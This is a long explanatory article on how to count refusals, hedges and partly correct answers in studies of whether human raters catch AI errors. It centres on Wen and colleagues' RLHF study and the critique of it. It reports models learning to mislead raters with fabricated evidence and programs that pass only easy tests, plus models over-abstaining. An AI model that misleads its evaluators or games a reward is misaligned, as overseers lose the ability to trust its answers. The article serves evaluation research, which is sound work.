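# How to count refusals, hedged replies and partly correct answers when testing whether human raters catch AI errors

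## What does a ground-truth-stratified rater study measure?

A ground-truth-stratified rater study measures how well people judge whether an AI model's answers are correct. Researchers choose questions whose correct answers they know, show the model's answers to raters who don't know the correct ones, and ask whether each answer is correct. They then report how often raters approved the correct answers and, separately, how often they approved the incorrect ones. Researchers often use these studies to compare a model before and after a stage of training and find out whether its mistakes became harder to spot.

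The training in question is usually preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's ratings of sample answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This rewards correctness only as far as people's ratings track it, so a model can raise its score by getting more questions right or by presenting wrong answers more persuasively. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that their models raised their scores mainly by becoming more persuasive, though *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, disputes how they set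 up the training.

Approval may rise after preference training because the answers are better or because their errors are harder to see. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a second source of information about each answer.

That source is the ground truth, meaning whatever settles whether an answer is correct. For factual questions it is an answer key. For programs it is usually a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs a correct program must produce. The rater is the person whose judgement the study is testing, and judges each answer without seeing the ground truth. The grader uses the ground truth to assign the answer's true category, and can be a person, a program that runs the tests, or another language model. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its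 grader is a ChatGPT model that receives the reference answer along with the answer to be graded. SimpleQA has no raters in this sense, because it measures the model rather than anyone's ability to check the model.

Ground truth can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of their questions and traced 28 of the mismatches with the answer key to faults in the data, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that contradict each other. They estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. In a rater study, if the model is right and the key is wrong, a careful rater who approves the answer is recorded as having missed an error.

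### The two-by-two table

The grader assigns each answer a true category and the rater gives a verdict on it, so every answer falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Incorrect answer | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A grader's mistake puts an answer in the wrong row, and a rater's mistake puts it in the wrong column. We can calculate five rates from the table, which differ as much in their denominators as in their numerators.

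| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers | all answers | 50/100 = 50% |
| Approval rate | approved answers | all answers | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | incorrect answers that raters approve | all incorrect answers | 20/50 = 40% |
| Share of correct answers rejected | correct answers that raters reject | all correct answers | 10/50 = 20% |
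| Rater error rate | incorrect answers approved plus correct answers rejected | all answers | 30/100 = 30% |

Accuracy measures the model's performance and does not depend on the raters. The false positive rate and the share of correct answers rejected measure how raters judge this particular model's answers with the time and tools the study allowed. Approval and the rater error rate depend on both the model's accuracy and the raters' judgments.

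The false positive rate is the measure that readers misread most often. It is the chance that an incorrect answer is approved. In the example, it is 40%, because 20 of the 50 incorrect answers were approved. Those 20 answers are also 20% of all answers and 33% of the approved answers. Someone who relies on approved answers would want the 33%, which is the chance that an approved answer is wrong.

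Medical researchers have used the same layout for decades to evaluate diagnostic tests. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, describe the standard design, which compares a new "index test" with a "reference standard", the best available method for determining whether a patient has the condition. Here the rater is the index test and the ground truth is the reference standard. Sensitivity, the probability of a positive result in a patient who has the condition, corresponds to the share of correct answers that raters approve (80% in the example). Specificity, the probability of a negative result in a patient without it, corresponds to the share of incorrect answers that raters reject (60%). The false positive rate is one minus the specificity.

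### Approval as a weighted sum

The approval rate follows exactly from three of these quantities:

approval rate = accuracy × share of correct answers approved + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

With the invented counts this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity for language models that serve as judges. In that setting people supply the truth and a model supplies the fallible verdict, which reverses the roles in a rater study, but the identity holds in both cases.

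Approval rate is therefore a biased measure of accuracy, and the direction of the bias depends on the accuracy itself. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its approval rate overstates accuracy for any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates it for any model above that. In the invented study the crossover is at two thirds, so the 60% approval rate overstates the accuracy of a model that is right half the time. A judge who approves everything gives every model a score of 100%.

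The identity also shows how approval can rise. Suppose approval in the invented study goes from 60% to 70% after training. Each of the three outcomes below, also invented, would produce that rise.

| Invented case | Accuracy | Correct answers approved | False positive rate | Approval rate | Rater error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| After: more answers are right | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% | 25% |
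| After: errors are harder to see | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| After: right answers are easier to recognise | 50% | 100% | 40% | 70% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at approval could not tell whether errors had become harder to see or right answers easier to recognise. Accuracy is unchanged in both cases. In the first case, raters pass 30 wrong answers in every hundred where they used to pass 20. The second change is welcome, because the model explains its correct answers better and raters stop rejecting them. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported improvements may come from judgement errors of this sort and not from better models.

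If the raters' two error tendencies are known, one can run the identity backwards and recover accuracy from approval alone:

accuracy = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (share of correct answers approved − false positive rate)

For the original example this gives (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5, which is correct. The correction goes back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Measuring raters once and then applying it to every later model requires what *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls a "judge-invariance assumption", that the judge errs at the same rates on every model's answers. Preference training could break this assumption. In the invented case where errors became harder to see, the correction with the old rates gives (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 75%, when the true accuracy is still 50%. Researchers who want to know whether training changed the raters'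 error rates have to measure those rates again, on the new model's answers and against the ground truth.

### Replies that fit neither row

All of this takes for granted that each answer is either correct or incorrect. Many replies are not so obliging. Consider four, all invented:

- Asked for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, the model replies that it cannot give medical advice.
- Asked who designed a certain bridge, it replies "I don't know."
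- Asked when the bridge opened, it replies "Possibly 1932, but I'm not certain and you should check." The key gives 1932.
- Asked for a program, it supplies one that passes 18 of 20 tests.

The reply about the painkiller is a refusal, because the model declines the request. Refusals and "I don't know" are both abstentions, replies that give no answer. They contain nothing to compare with the key, so a rater asked whether "I don't know" is correct has no good way to respond. The reply about 1932 is a committed answer, because it gives one date, but it contains a hedge, wording that weakens the commitment. If a rater rejects it because of the hedge, it is unclear whether the rater has made a mistake. The program is a partly correct answer. It is wrong under a rule that requires passing every test, but a rater who tries three or four sensible inputs may well see it work each time.

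Researchers must decide whether to count such replies as correct, as incorrect or as a separate category. They must also decide which rates include that category in their denominators. These two decisions are easy to confuse, and a coding rule specifies both.

How a study grades abstentions can determine whether they count in the denominator. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing examinations, counts refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs as incorrect, so they stay in the total and a model cannot raise its apparent accuracy by abstaining on the hard questions. When abstentions have their own category, the denominator is a separate choice. SimpleQA has such a category, "not attempted", and Wei and colleagues report two rates. "Overall correct" divides the correct answers by all questions, and "correct given attempted" divides them by the questions the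 model tried. With the same grades, GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first rate, 38.2% to 28.9%, and trailed it on the second, 38.0% to 44.5%, because Claude left 35% of the questions unattempted and GPT-4o left 1%.

Metrics with the same name can have different denominators. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) and *KGHaluBench* (2026) are both benchmarks of factual knowledge that report a "hallucination rate" and recognise abstentions as a category. *AA-Omniscience* divides incorrect answers by all replies that were not correct, including abstentions. *KGHaluBench* excludes abstentions from the denominator of its first-stage rate. If a model gives 40 correct answers, 30 incorrect ones and 30 abstentions, and every incorrect answer counts as a hallucination, the first formula gives 30/60, or 50%, and the second gives 30/70, or 43%. A single paper can also treat the same reply differently across metrics.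 In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a completed reply with no readable choice counts as incorrect in the accuracy figure but is excluded from the denominator of the abstention figures.

Partly correct answers require the same two decisions. *AA-Omniscience* puts them in a separate category and includes them in the denominators of both its accuracy and its hallucination rate, so a partly correct answer makes both figures lower than they would be if it were excluded.

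The choice also affects the false positive rate in a rater study. Suppose the invented study of 100 answers had 20 more replies, all "I don't know", and raters approved none of them.

| Coding rule for the 20 abstentions | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as incorrect | 50/120 = 42% | 20/70 = 29% |
| Separate category, outside both denominators | 50/100 = 50% | 20/50 = 40% |
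| Separate category, inside the denominator for accuracy only | 50/120 = 42% | 20/50 = 40% |

The last two rules agree on the category but produce different accuracies. The first makes the raters look considerably better at catching errors because it credits them with rejecting 20 replies that no one would have mistaken for correct answers. The raters approved the same 20 wrong answers in every row.

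Studies of diagnostic tests face a similar problem when scans are too blurred to read or results fall between positive and negative. Stahlmann and colleagues found that studies often drop such cases, and they caution that leaving out the in-between results can overstate a test's accuracy because the remaining cases are the clear ones. Dropping every partly correct program from a rater study could have a similar effect if those programs are the hardest to judge. They describe a reporting format that starts with a table of counts, with six cells when only the index test can be inconclusive and nine when the reference standard can be too. In a rater study, the nine-cell table would have a third row for replies that are neither correct nor incorrect and a third column for raters who cannot decide. Readers can use those nine counts to calculate the rates under any of the rules above.

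## How did the best-known study treat answers that were neither plainly right nor wrong?

The best-known study to analyze correct and incorrect answers separately is Wen and colleagues' test of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), published in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They chose two tasks in which a computer could check every answer, and their coding rules had no category between right and wrong. The model had to choose one of two options on reading questions, and its programs had to pass every test on programming problems.

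### What counted as correct

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments language models process). Each question has four options, and three to five people with no time limit settled which one is right. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct option and the wrong option that had drawn the most votes. The model had to name an option and argue for it, but was graded only on the option, so a reply that named the right one was correct even if the argument rested on an invented quotation.

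The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark whose problems have an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the study counted the program as correct only if it passed every test.

Each reading question had only two options, and raters had to say which was right. Rejecting the model's choice meant endorsing the other option, so a rater who caught a mistake also picked the right answer. A rater who guessed would be right half the time. For programs, raters could reject an answer by finding one input that produced the wrong output, even if they didn't know how to solve the problem.

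### How the models were trained

Wen and colleagues created the "before" models by training two small open models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, to imitate example answers. They then applied preference training in three versions. For reading, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of answers and arguments on questions of this kind (the "task-specific" reward) and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models (the "general" reward).

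Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how raters check programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in APPS, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. A program gets the full reward even if it fails every test except the two easy ones, so the reward encourages partly correct answers that the coding rule counts as incorrect.

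### Raters and sampling

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35. They used a ten-item practice round to drop people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students, and kept ten after removing others for cheating or carelessness. Dropping people who always agreed probably lowered the false positive rate both before and after training, so the figures come from fairly careful raters.

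Raters had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own inputs. They rated their confidence that the answer was correct in steps of 25%, and only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. They did not know which model had written a reply. No rater saw the same question twice, so the before and after verdicts on a question came from different people.

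Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions per dataset. In 200 of these, the two models were either both right or both wrong, and the researchers kept a balance between those two groups. In the other 50, one model was right and the other was wrong. If the balance was even, each dataset's sample had about 100 questions that both models got wrong.

Such a sample has a different mix from the full set of questions, so a plain average over the 250 would be misleading. Wen and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the verdicts. The invented numbers below show how such a correction works.

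| Questions | Share of full set | Number in sample | Approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 50% | 100 | 60 |
| Both models right | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| One right, one wrong | 30% | 50 | 35 |

The plain average is 175/250, or 70%. Weighting each group by its share of the full set gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.3 × 70% = 67%. The 50 questions in the last row carry 30% of the weight, so a few unusual verdicts there can noticeably shift the result.

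Accuracy, the approval rate and the rater error rate use the full sample with this reweighting. The false positive rate uses only the both-wrong subset, the questions that the model answered incorrectly both before and after training. Wen and colleagues restricted it this way to compare both models on the same questions, although the wrong answers can still differ.

### The results

Approval rose in all three versions, while accuracy barely improved.

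| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two-test reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the abstract, Wen and colleagues write that the false positive rate "increases by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS". These figures are percentage points. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS, which are relative increases of about 59% and 62%. The QuALITY figure comes from the task-specific reward; under the general reward, the rate rose by 23.5 points.

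After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The two QuALITY rows also start from different false positive rates, 41.0% and 46.7%, although the "before" model is the same. One reason is that the both-wrong subset depends on which questions the trained model gets wrong, so each reward has its own subset. Random differences between questions and raters may also explain some of the gap.

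The other rates allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate over all wrong answers. Adding the approval rate to the rater error rate counts every approved wrong answer twice and every correct answer once. Hence:

share of all answers that are wrong and approved = (approval rate + rater error rate − accuracy) / 2

In the invented table of 100 answers in the previous section, this gives (60% + 30% − 50%) / 2 = 20%, which matches the 20 approved wrong answers. Under the general reward on QuALITY, approval rose by 9.4 points and rater error by 7.4. If accuracy stayed at about half, close to the figures on ICLR Blogposts, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by about 8.4 points. With half of the answers wrong, the false positive rate over all wrong answers would then have risen by about 17 points. That is less than the 23.5-point increase on the both-wrong subset, but still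 large.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of raters under the task-specific reward (p = 0.003), 76% under the general reward (p = 0.003) and 90% in programming (p = 0.049). The programming result, which came from only ten raters, has the weakest statistical support. Laziness does not explain the result either, because raters used the full three minutes on reading questions for both models. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

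### Where the in-between replies went

Applied literally, the coding rules dispose of every kind of reply.

| Kind of reply | QuALITY | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or "I don't know" | Incorrect, because it names no option | Incorrect, because it contains no working program |
| Heavily caveated answer | Correct if the option is right | Correct if the program passes every test |
| Partly correct answer | Correct if the option is right, however poor the argument | Incorrect |
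| Unfinished reply | Depends on the option, if it names one | Incorrect unless the program still passes every test |

The design largely ruled out refusals. Wen and colleagues had trained the starting models on examples that always chose an option or supplied a program, so the attempt rate should have been close to 100% both before and after preference training. If the models hardly ever refused, a change in refusals cannot explain the rise in the false positive rate. But the study cannot show how raters respond to refusals, or whether preference training makes a model attempt questions it used to decline.

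Hedging varied little as well. In the examples Wen and colleagues print, replies from both models open with the same formula, "I think Answer B is right" (or A). Any difference in caution would have to be in the argument that follows, and they did not measure caution there. They found that the trained model's fabricated evidence was more convincing to raters and its arguments more consistent. Dropping caveats could also make raters more likely to approve an answer, and this design does not isolate that effect.

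The QuALITY rule counts a right option with a bad argument as correct, which matters in one side experiment. The researchers trained models on true correctness instead of predicted approval and had raters judge 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under preference training, which supports the researchers' view that the flawed reward was to blame. On QuALITY, however, the training had rewarded only the choice of option, so the arguments were generally unconvincing, and this led raters to choose "unsure". When the option was right, the study counted "unsure" as a rater error, even though the rater may have been right to doubt the argument.

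Some wrong answers on QuALITY barely committed to an option. Wen and colleagues describe arguments from the starting model that begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. One rater said that such an argument left it unclear which option was correct. The study counted these replies as incorrect because they named a wrong option, but raters can spot them without opening the passage. After preference training, the arguments were more consistent. The false positive rate may have risen partly because self-contradicting replies disappeared and partly because the fabricated evidence became more convincing. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed without counts of each kind of reply.

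In programming, the study counted every program without a perfect score as incorrect. The printed examples range from a program that passed none of the tests to programs that passed more than half. Raters could often dismiss the starting model's wrong programs after their first test, whereas some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, yet the study counted both kinds as equally incorrect. The both-wrong subset compares the same problems before and after training, but the programs can fail in different ways, and the two-test reward pushed the model towards programs that fail only on harder inputs. As Wen and colleagues claim, this makes the faults harder for raters to find. A separate category for partly correct programs would have shown how much of the increase came from programs that mostly worked.

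Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they asked raters only to judge answers as correct or incorrect, and suggest that more detailed feedback might be more robust. They also say they did not cover open-ended question answering, where refusals, caveats and partly correct answers are common because the model doesn't have to choose from fixed options.

### The critique and the reply

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on the study, but when they reran its code they found problems in the training, which they describe on ICLR Blogposts. The QuALITY training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o's answer was no in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the model's argument,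 but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

Using the original code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reproduced the original study's pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. Their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The remaining 2% or so included replies from which their program could not extract an answer. The original study's starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

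The coding rule is part of this problem. For a model given only the first few hundred tokens of a story, "the passage doesn't say" would often be the honest reply. The format did not allow that reply, so a blind guess was treated as a committed answer, and about half of such guesses would count as correct. The reward then went to the guesses with the best-sounding arguments.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll next fixed the set-up for the general reward. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can take in a whole story, gave the full text to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy. This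 weakens their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original pattern. The newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference, but the researchers did not test the two separately.

They did not retrain a model for the task-specific reward or for programming. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited replies to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are harder to read. They also did not recruit any raters, so they have no false positive rate for the repaired model.

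When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first posted the critique, in December 2025, they included a reply from Wen's team. Wen's team argue that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They add that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still call the deception unintended, because they never prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

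The reply addresses whether the flaws were accidental, but it is less convincing on whether they were realistic. The study's own raters had the passage for three minutes and could look up at least some of the evidence, while the reward model had none of it. Wen and colleagues also presented their training as standard practice, and their paper never mentions the missing text, a point raised in the critique. None of this changes the fact that raters approved 70.2% of the general-reward model's wrong answers on the both-wrong subset. It remains unclear whether preference training with complete inputs would produce a model that misleads raters to the same degree, and neither side has tested that with people.

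### Unfinished replies in the replication

The repaired set-up created a new problem in coding replies. In the original study, the model named its option before arguing for it, so a reply cut off by the length limit still contained an answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had the model reason first, so a reply could be cut off before it gave an answer.

The study reports a dip in accuracy during the first 75 training steps, which coincided with a temporary increase in incomplete responses while the model was still learning the format. This dip would be expected if the scoring program counted a reply without an answer as incorrect. The study doesn't state the rule, but its starting figure also suggests this. In one run, accuracy rose from 36% to 70%, although guessing between two options should give about 50%. A model that guessed and left 28% of its replies unfinished would score 36% if each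 unfinished reply counted as incorrect (0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36). The low figure may also be partly due to chance if it comes from a single training step, since 30,000 examples over 536 steps is only about 56 per step. Elsewhere, the study gives the initial accuracy as 49%, which is much closer to guessing, and doesn't explain the difference.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 28% of replies were unfinished at the start and none at the end.

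| Coding rule for unfinished replies | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as incorrect | 36% | 70% | 34 points |
| Leave them out of the denominator | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

On these assumptions, 14 of the 34 points come from learning to finish a reply rather than from reading the story better. The main finding holds under either rule, because a model that guesses cannot get far above 50% by finishing its replies, and this one reached 70%. The coding rule would matter more if raters had judged the unfinished replies. Counting those replies as incorrect would lower the false positive rate at the start, as it did with the 20 abstentions in the previous section, and the rate would then rise as the model learned to finish.

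## How should a refusal or an "I don't know" count?

The unfinished replies in the replication contained no answer because the model reached its length limit. A model may also give no answer because it doesn't know, because its developer trained it to decline such requests, or because no answer exists. Benchmarks usually put most of these replies in one category, but a rule that suits one kind can make no sense for another. The examples below are invented.

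| Why there is no answer | Question and reply | When this is the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | When did this bridge open? "I don't know." | The model would probably have guessed wrong |
| Policy refusal | Which of these chemicals react violently? "I can't help with that." | Answering would do harm |
| Request for more information | What is the population of Springfield? "Which Springfield?" | The question is ambiguous |
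| Off-task text | When did the treaty lapse? A paragraph on how treaties work | Never |
| Cut-off output | What is the total? Working that stops before the total | Never |
| No possible answer | What is the butler's middle name? "The novel doesn't give one." | The novel gives no middle name |

"I don't know" is evidence about the model's knowledge, but a policy refusal is not, because the model may know the answer and would give it under a looser policy. A request for more information would often lead to an answer in a real conversation, but many tests allow only one reply. Whether output is cut off depends partly on the length limit the researchers chose. The last row is the only one where the ground truth makes abstaining correct.

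Wei and colleagues tell SimpleQA's grader to mark both "I don't know" and a request for more context as "not attempted". *AA-Omniscience* uses a grade of the same name for refusals, empty replies, admissions of ignorance and requests for context or tools. Readers can't tell from either benchmark's "not attempted" total whether a model knows little or often declines to answer. The two benchmarks also seem to treat off-task text differently. SimpleQA's "not attempted" includes any reply that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, so the paragraph on treaties would belong there. *AA-Omniscience* marks a reply incorrect if its meaning differs from the reference, so it would probably mark the same paragraph incorrect.

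An abstention can still contain factual claims. One of Wei and colleagues' grading examples asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. If a model replies that it can't answer without searching the web, but that Obama has two children, the reply is graded as not attempted. If it replies that it doesn't know the names, but that he has three children, the reply is graded as incorrect. A rater study has good reason to group the second reply with the wrong answers, because it contains a false statement that a rater could catch or miss.

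How often models abstain depends on their instructions. The prompt in *AA-Omniscience* tells them that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Even so, 35 of the 36 models in its first round attempted at least 65% of the questions, and the other attempted 42%.

### Four rules for the same replies

Suppose a study collects 100 replies and asks raters whether each is correct. Fifty are correct, and raters approve 40 of them. Twenty are wrong, and raters approve eight. The other 30 are refusals or "I don't know" replies to questions that have answers, and raters approve none.

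| Coding rule for the 30 abstentions | Accuracy | False positive rate | Share of "correct" replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 50/100 = 50% | 8/50 = 16% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Excluded | 50/70 = 71.4% | 8/20 = 40% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Correct | 80/100 = 80% | 8/20 = 40% | 40/80 = 50% |
| Own category | 50% of all, 71.4% of attempts | 8/20 = 40% | 10/50 = 20% |

The best argument for counting abstentions as incorrect is that the person who asked wanted an answer and didn't get one. A model also gains nothing by skipping hard questions, and the grader doesn't have to work out why an answer is missing. But, as with the 20 abstentions in the first section, the rule makes raters look better at catching errors than they are. Here it cuts the false positive rate from 40% to 16%. The rule also rewards guessing, since a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention and a lucky one gains a point.

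Counting abstentions as incorrect can also hide a large difference between systems. In *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well healthcare assistants remember a patient's earlier consultations, and scored every reply as either correct or not. Two of the memory systems, ReMem and HippoRAG-v2, had almost the same average accuracy (33.9% and 33.7%) when the researchers added no irrelevant conversations. But 60% of ReMem's incorrect replies were confident wrong answers rather than abstentions, compared with 92% of HippoRAG-v2's. These were the lowest and highest shares among the 12 systems compared on this measure. ReMem's failures were much more likely to be abstentions, which are safer than confident wrong answers in a medical setting.

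Excluding abstentions removes the distortion from the false positive rate. All the rates then describe replies that give raters something to check, and 40% fairly summarizes how often these raters accept this model's wrong answers. But the scores then depend on which questions the model chooses to answer. If it attempted only ten easy questions out of a hundred and got nine right, its accuracy would be 90%. The false positive rate can change too, because a model that abstains where its mistakes would have been clumsy leaves raters with the more convincing ones. This makes before-and-after comparisons harder when training changes which questions a model skips.

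Counting abstentions as correct makes sense when nobody could answer the question. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, asked some questions about invented people and places and told the models to reply "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" when uncertain. The answer key listed an invented name for each question, which no model could have known. One of the researchers checked 50 of these cases and judged 46 replies correct that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Yu and colleagues conclude that an abstention should count as correct when the answer can't be known.

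Yu and colleagues count some abstentions as real failures, which they call over-abstention. They examined 251 failures on questions that required a model to combine facts it had given correctly when asked about each one separately. In 27 of these, the model abstained, for example when asked whether the discovery of penicillin or the end of the First World War came first.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, also counts an abstention as correct only where the model should abstain. Of the 50 main test items, the supplied text answered ten. For the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or the prompt pressed the model for an answer it couldn't support. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o reached 98% accuracy while abstaining on 82% of items. It abstained correctly on 40 items, answered nine correctly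 and abstained on one it could have answered, so most of its accuracy came from correct abstentions. A program that always abstained would score 80% on these items, more than the 70% GPT-4o scored without the instruction.

Hintsanen gave models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. As Hintsanen points out, accuracy in this test is the abstention rate, so it doesn't measure how many facts a model gets right.

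In the invented study, all 30 abstentions were on questions that have answers, so counting them as correct serves no purpose. Counting them this way raises accuracy to 80% and raises the share of "correct" replies that raters reject from 20% to 50%. The raters then look unreasonably strict, but the rejection rate rises only because they didn't accept "I don't know" as a correct answer.

Giving abstentions their own category suits a rater study best, because readers can still work out the figures under the other three rules. But the grader must be able to recognise an abstention, and no single score sums up the result. If 30 abstentions were split evenly among the six kinds, each kind would have only five, so one approval would change its approval rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers still have to choose a headline accuracy, and either figure can mislead without the attempt rate, which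 is 70% here. They can handle unanswerable questions separately by marking them in the key before the study and counting abstentions on them as correct.

### What approval of an abstention means

Raters in the invented study approved no abstentions, which is plausible if the study asked "Is this correct?" If it asked "Is this a good reply?", many might approve, because an honest "I don't know" is better than a made-up date. Their approval would not mean that an error had fooled them. Approving a policy refusal would mostly show that they agreed with the policy, and approving a request for more information would mostly show that they also found the question ambiguous.

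Even the question "Is this correct?" is unclear when a reply makes no claim to check. One rater may choose "correct" because the model was right not to guess, while another may choose "incorrect" because the reply gives no answer. In the table below, only the number of the 30 abstentions that raters approve changes, and their verdicts on the 70 committed answers stay the same. These counts are invented too.

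| Abstentions approved | False positive rate if abstentions are incorrect | False positive rate if excluded or in their own category | Share of "correct" replies rejected if abstentions are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 8/50 = 16% | 8/20 = 40% | 40/80 = 50% |
| 15 of 30 | 23/50 = 46% | 8/20 = 40% | 25/80 = 31% |
| 30 of 30 | 38/50 = 76% | 8/20 = 40% | 10/80 = 13% |

If abstentions count as incorrect, the false positive rate ranges from 16% to 76%, even though raters treat the 20 wrong answers the same way in every case. Most of that variation comes from how raters interpreted the question. If a study changed the question's wording between its "before" and "after" rounds, the rate could rise sharply without any change in the raters' ability to spot errors.

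Researchers can avoid this by asking whether the reply gives an answer and, if it does, whether that answer is correct. They can still ask whether the reply was good, as long as they report those verdicts separately. The distinction between a good reply and a correct answer also matters when comparing a rater study with the ratings used in preference training, which often record which of two replies a person prefers. Someone can prefer "I don't know" to a bad guess when rating replies for training and then, without contradicting themselves, say in the study that "I don't know" is not a correct answer.

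### SimpleQA's grades and scores

SimpleQA grades a reply as correct if it gives the full reference answer without contradicting it, and as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with hedging. A reply that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it is "not attempted". In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is graded incorrect, and telling the user to look it up online is graded "not attempted".

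A reply can therefore sound like an answer and still count as "not attempted". If the key says a paper has 120,000 citations, the grader's instructions classify "more than 50k" as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. In a rater study, researchers would still have to decide how to count that reply, because it is true and a rater could reasonably approve it, but it doesn't answer the question with the required precision.

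The benchmark's two accuracy measures can rank models differently, as they did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The table with those results also includes a more extreme case, involving two smaller models, though the models in it are now old.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% | 38.4 |
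| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% | 8.2 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of "overall correct" (the "Correct" column) and "correct given attempted". A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a model can't get a high F-score by doing well on only one measure. But GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have nearly the same F-score, even though over 1,000 questions raters would see about 905 wrong answers from GPT-4o mini and 196 from Claude 3 Haiku.

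The F-score also encourages guessing. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* questions not attempted, the formula is:

F-score = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

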